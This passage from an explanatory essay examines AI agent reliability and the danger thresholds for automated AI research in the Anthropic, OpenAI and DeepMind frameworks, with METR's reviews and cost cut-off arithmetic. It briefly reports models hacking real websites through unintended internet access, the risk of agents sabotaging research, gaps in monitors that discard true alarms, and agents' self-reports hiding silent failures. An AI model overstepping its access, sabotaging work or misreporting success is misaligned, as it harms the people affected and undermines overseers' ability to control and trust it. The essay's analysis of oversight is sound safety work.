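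Testers who repeat each task can also publish the results of every run, as METR does for many models. Zhao needed those records to test for rising and falling failure rates. A report could at least state the agent's budget and harness, and the shares of tasks it solved always, sometimes and never.

Such reports would be hardest to produce for very long work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks evaluate episodes lasting minutes, and that nobody has settled what it means for an agent to "survive" a session of several days. An agent that finishes nine-tenths of a week's job and leaves clear notes about the rest fails under METR's scoring, even though a person could finish the remaining work in an afternoon.

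## What this means for deployment thresholds

A deployment threshold is a stated level of capability or reliability at which a model's permitted uses or required safeguards change. A reliability threshold determines whether an agent may do a particular job unattended, while a danger threshold determines whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, such as tighter security for the files that contain it.

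An agent's need for human redirection counts against deployment under a reliability threshold but suggests lower risk under a danger threshold. If tests show that an agent needs a person to redirect it about once in every day-long task, a bank that hoped to let it handle customers' accounts unsupervised should keep a person supervising it. A company that fears its model could soon run AI research by itself may find the same result reassuring.

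### One test, two uses

Underestimating what an agent can do is cautious when judging its reliability but reckless when judging its danger. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that discarded its private reasoning. A firm that will run the agent in that harness should plan around the lower score. A developer assessing danger should use the higher score, because others with access to the model can also improve the harness.

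A danger test should allow repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds once in twenty tries is useless for most unattended work, but someone who can run it a hundred times and recognize a success will almost certainly get one. The test should also allow expert help, since part of the worry is what a skilled team could do with the model. METR's time horizons exclude such help, so they can understate what people and agents achieve together.

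### Three companies' danger thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is that AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

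Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.

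In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it made research much faster but other factors slowed research down, so that overall progress stayed level. Its reason was that the level trend might continue. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates accelerating AI research from automating it.

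| Company | Threshold for a speed-up | Threshold for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate of progress | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research agent |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Models could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at similar cost |

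All three companies would count a large enough speed-up even if people still directed the work.

### Does the need for steering keep the risk low?

The argument for low risk has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model needs human steering on long tasks.
2. A model that needs steering cannot automate research.
3. So the risk from automated research is low.

Part of Anthropic's own argument resembles this. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covered models in use on July 15, Anthropic judged that its models could not yet replace its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one of the tests behind that judgment, CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

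There was good evidence in 2026 that models need steering. OpenAI's researchers intervened in over half of their agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, though a logged intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study seldom used sound criticism to improve their research. But the need for steering seems to be shrinking. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session had already fallen in late 2025.

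A better harness can also suddenly reduce how much human steering an agent needs, without any new model for a safety team to assess. A company that relies on agents needing steering as a safeguard would have to check that they still need it after every change to the harness.

A model that needs steering can still automate research, unless "automate" means doing all the work. If each agent needed five minutes of advice every two hours, one researcher could keep 24 agents busy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. The company reports that they produced eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

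Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Only part of progress comes from better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to make up for computing power that grows as before. If growth is measured on a logarithmic scale,

required speed-up in algorithms = 2 + (growth from computing ÷ growth from algorithms).

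In Anthropic's example the two sources contribute equally, so the answer is 3. This agrees with the 81-fold gain, since 81 = 3 × 3³. Cotra puts the figure at 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, if labor and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labor 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as progress continues, but she calls her estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

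Agents can speed up research tenfold even if they still need people to steer them. Suppose deciding what to do and judging the results used to take 10% of a researcher's time, and agents now do the other 90% almost instantly. The researcher can spend the whole day steering and get ten times as much done.

But the same arithmetic also partly supports the premise. If people keep a share *s* of the original work and cannot do it any faster, labor can't speed up by more than 1 ÷ *s*. With *s* = 10%, Cotra's square-root rule and Anthropic's example give a yearly gain of at most about 97-fold. Anthropic's most acute fear is a gain of 1,000-fold to ten-billion-fold within a year. The human share would have to fall below about 4% to reach even the bottom of that range. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of new ideas and any increase in computing power beyond the old trend. Still,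 it suggests that the need for steering is a real obstacle to runaway acceleration, though it would do little to prevent a doubling.

The conclusion could be true even though the argument for it is weak, but it covers only the risk from automated research. An agent that can't run a research program might still sabotage one. Steering gives limited protection against sabotage because the person who sets an agent's goals doesn't necessarily read its commands. Anthropic assesses sabotage separately and relies partly on automated monitoring. Mowshowitz doubts the company would notice trouble in time. He points to a test in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review afterward.

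### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating all of it. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

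In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

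In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both findings can hold because Anthropic treats a doubling as "a potential early warning", not as evidence that the danger has arrived.

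METR published a longer investigation on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarizes the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

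Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who sees only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An outsider applying the same threshold to public evidence might therefore reach a different answer than the company does.

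Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

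Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, it decided that the model did not trigger it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to that decision, citing METR's estimate of about 1.9, possibly as high as 3. He accepts Anthropic's judgments on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment.

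The public evidence supports "plausibly crossed" better than a firm yes or a firm no. The estimate of 1.9 is below Anthropic's threshold of 2, but nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell the two apart. The threshold also requires a trend likely to lead to still greater acceleration. This is a stronger reason for doubt in principle, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A better reason to doubt that the threshold was crossed is that the estimate comes mostly from well-defined tasks and drops to 1.4 in one reasonable analysis.

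Reaching a threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to halt training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, including far stronger security and comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble. Anthropic would also need an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

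### Rules for leaving an agent unattended

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for both high-risk AI systems and the people who oversee them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so these duties wouldn't normally cover an agent that repairs auth.ts.

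The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A company has to check which date currently applies to its system.

Article 14 sets no maximum failure rate. Its only numerical rule covers systems that identify people remotely by biometric traits such as faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. The power to stop a system also has limits, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed.

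Other safety fields do publish failure rates. Aviation authorities generally accept a failure that could destroy a large airliner only if they expect it less than once in a billion flight hours. But the numbers Anthropic publishes for its own agents concern how much it monitors them. According to Mowshowitz, one monitor reads a 25% sample of the potentially consequential steps that agents take in common programming tools, and staff review about 50 trajectories a week by hand. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two of the measured categories it also discards most of the true alarms.

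### A reliability threshold worked through

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix small bugs overnight and put each fix straight into its product. A good fix is worth $100. Automatic tests catch 80% of the bad fixes, and undoing each of those costs $20. A bad fix that gets through costs $2,000. The company could instead pay a reviewer $30 to read each fix before it goes live, and the reviewer would catch half of the bad fixes that the tests miss.

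The review saves money only when the reviewer finds something the tests missed. The agent should therefore work unattended if its failure rate is below

cut-off = cost of a review ÷ [(1 − *d*) × *r* × (*C* − *c*)].

Here *d* is the chance that the tests catch a bad fix, and *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches one the tests missed. *C* is the cost of a bad fix that gets through, and *c* is the cost of one that gets caught. The cut-off is 30 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 × 1,980), or about 15%. Between 15% and 22%, the company does better with a reviewer. Above 22%, the company loses money on the agent even with a reviewer.

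The next table varies the tests and the stakes. Its last column shows how many fixes in a row the company would have to find free of failures to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below the cut-off. This number is roughly 3 divided by the cut-off.

| Tests catch | Cost of a bad fix that gets through | Cut-off | Flawless fixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2,000 | 15% | 20 |
| 50% | $2,000 | 6% | 50 |
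| 80% | $200,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 |

A company can collect twenty examples in a week, but collecting two thousand may take longer than the model stays in use, and a new model or harness can make the old results irrelevant. For very costly failures, it is usually more practical to limit the damage, for example by releasing each fix to a few customers first, than to prove that the agent almost never fails.

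The checks also have to find silent failures. A company that relied on an agent's own reports of success would underestimate its failure rate, and might let the agent work unattended when a person should be supervising it.

The formula can mislead if the reviewer is careless. A reviewer who catches only 10% of what the tests miss raises the cut-off to 76%. This means the review isn't worth $30 for an agent that fails three times out of four, not that such an agent is fit to work alone. Without a useful reviewer, this agent is worth using only if it fails less than 19% of the time.

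### What is arbitrary in a cut-off

In the bug-fixing example, the costs determine the form of the rule, but the company has to guess some of them. It might value the loss of a customer's trust at $2,000 or $20,000, and that choice changes the cut-off almost tenfold. Its accounts may also omit harm to people outside the company.

Danger thresholds involve more guesswork, because nobody has observed the harm they are supposed to prevent. Nothing special is known to happen when progress doubles. By METR's rough estimate, Anthropic's pace is about at its own threshold, well short of OpenAI's factor of five, and arguably past Google DeepMind's "substantially". The baseline is also a choice, and descriptions of METR's differ. Mowshowitz describes it as March 2024 to October 2025, and Cotra as the twelve months before October 2025.

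Test scores can make such choices look more exact than they are. Anthropic excluded from CoBench the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so a model's score depends partly on what an older model could do. The 85% bar is a judgment about which score would correspond to replacing a research staff, and no company has confirmed it by replacing its staff with AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability, which leaves more to judgment. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and a threshold, but dropped the exact figure in 2024 because evaluation science could not support one.

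An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if a company sets it in advance. Mowshowitz wants companies to honor their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, since a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He would allow changes only on strong evidence. Anthropic had a sensible reason for its July revision, to exclude cases where progress isn't speeding up. But the revision took effect a week before the date of the model assessment in the August report, and outsiders will find it hard to trust a change made that close to an assessment.

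The exact position of the threshold matters less if a company decides how sure it must be of a crossing before it acts. Suppose strengthening safeguards too late would be ten times as bad as strengthening them too early. Acting is then worthwhile once the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. The ratio is a guess, but the company can publish it in advance and let others dispute it. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder safeguards. Under either approach, METR's finding that a crossing was plausible could have been reason enough to act, whether the true factor was 1.97 or 2.
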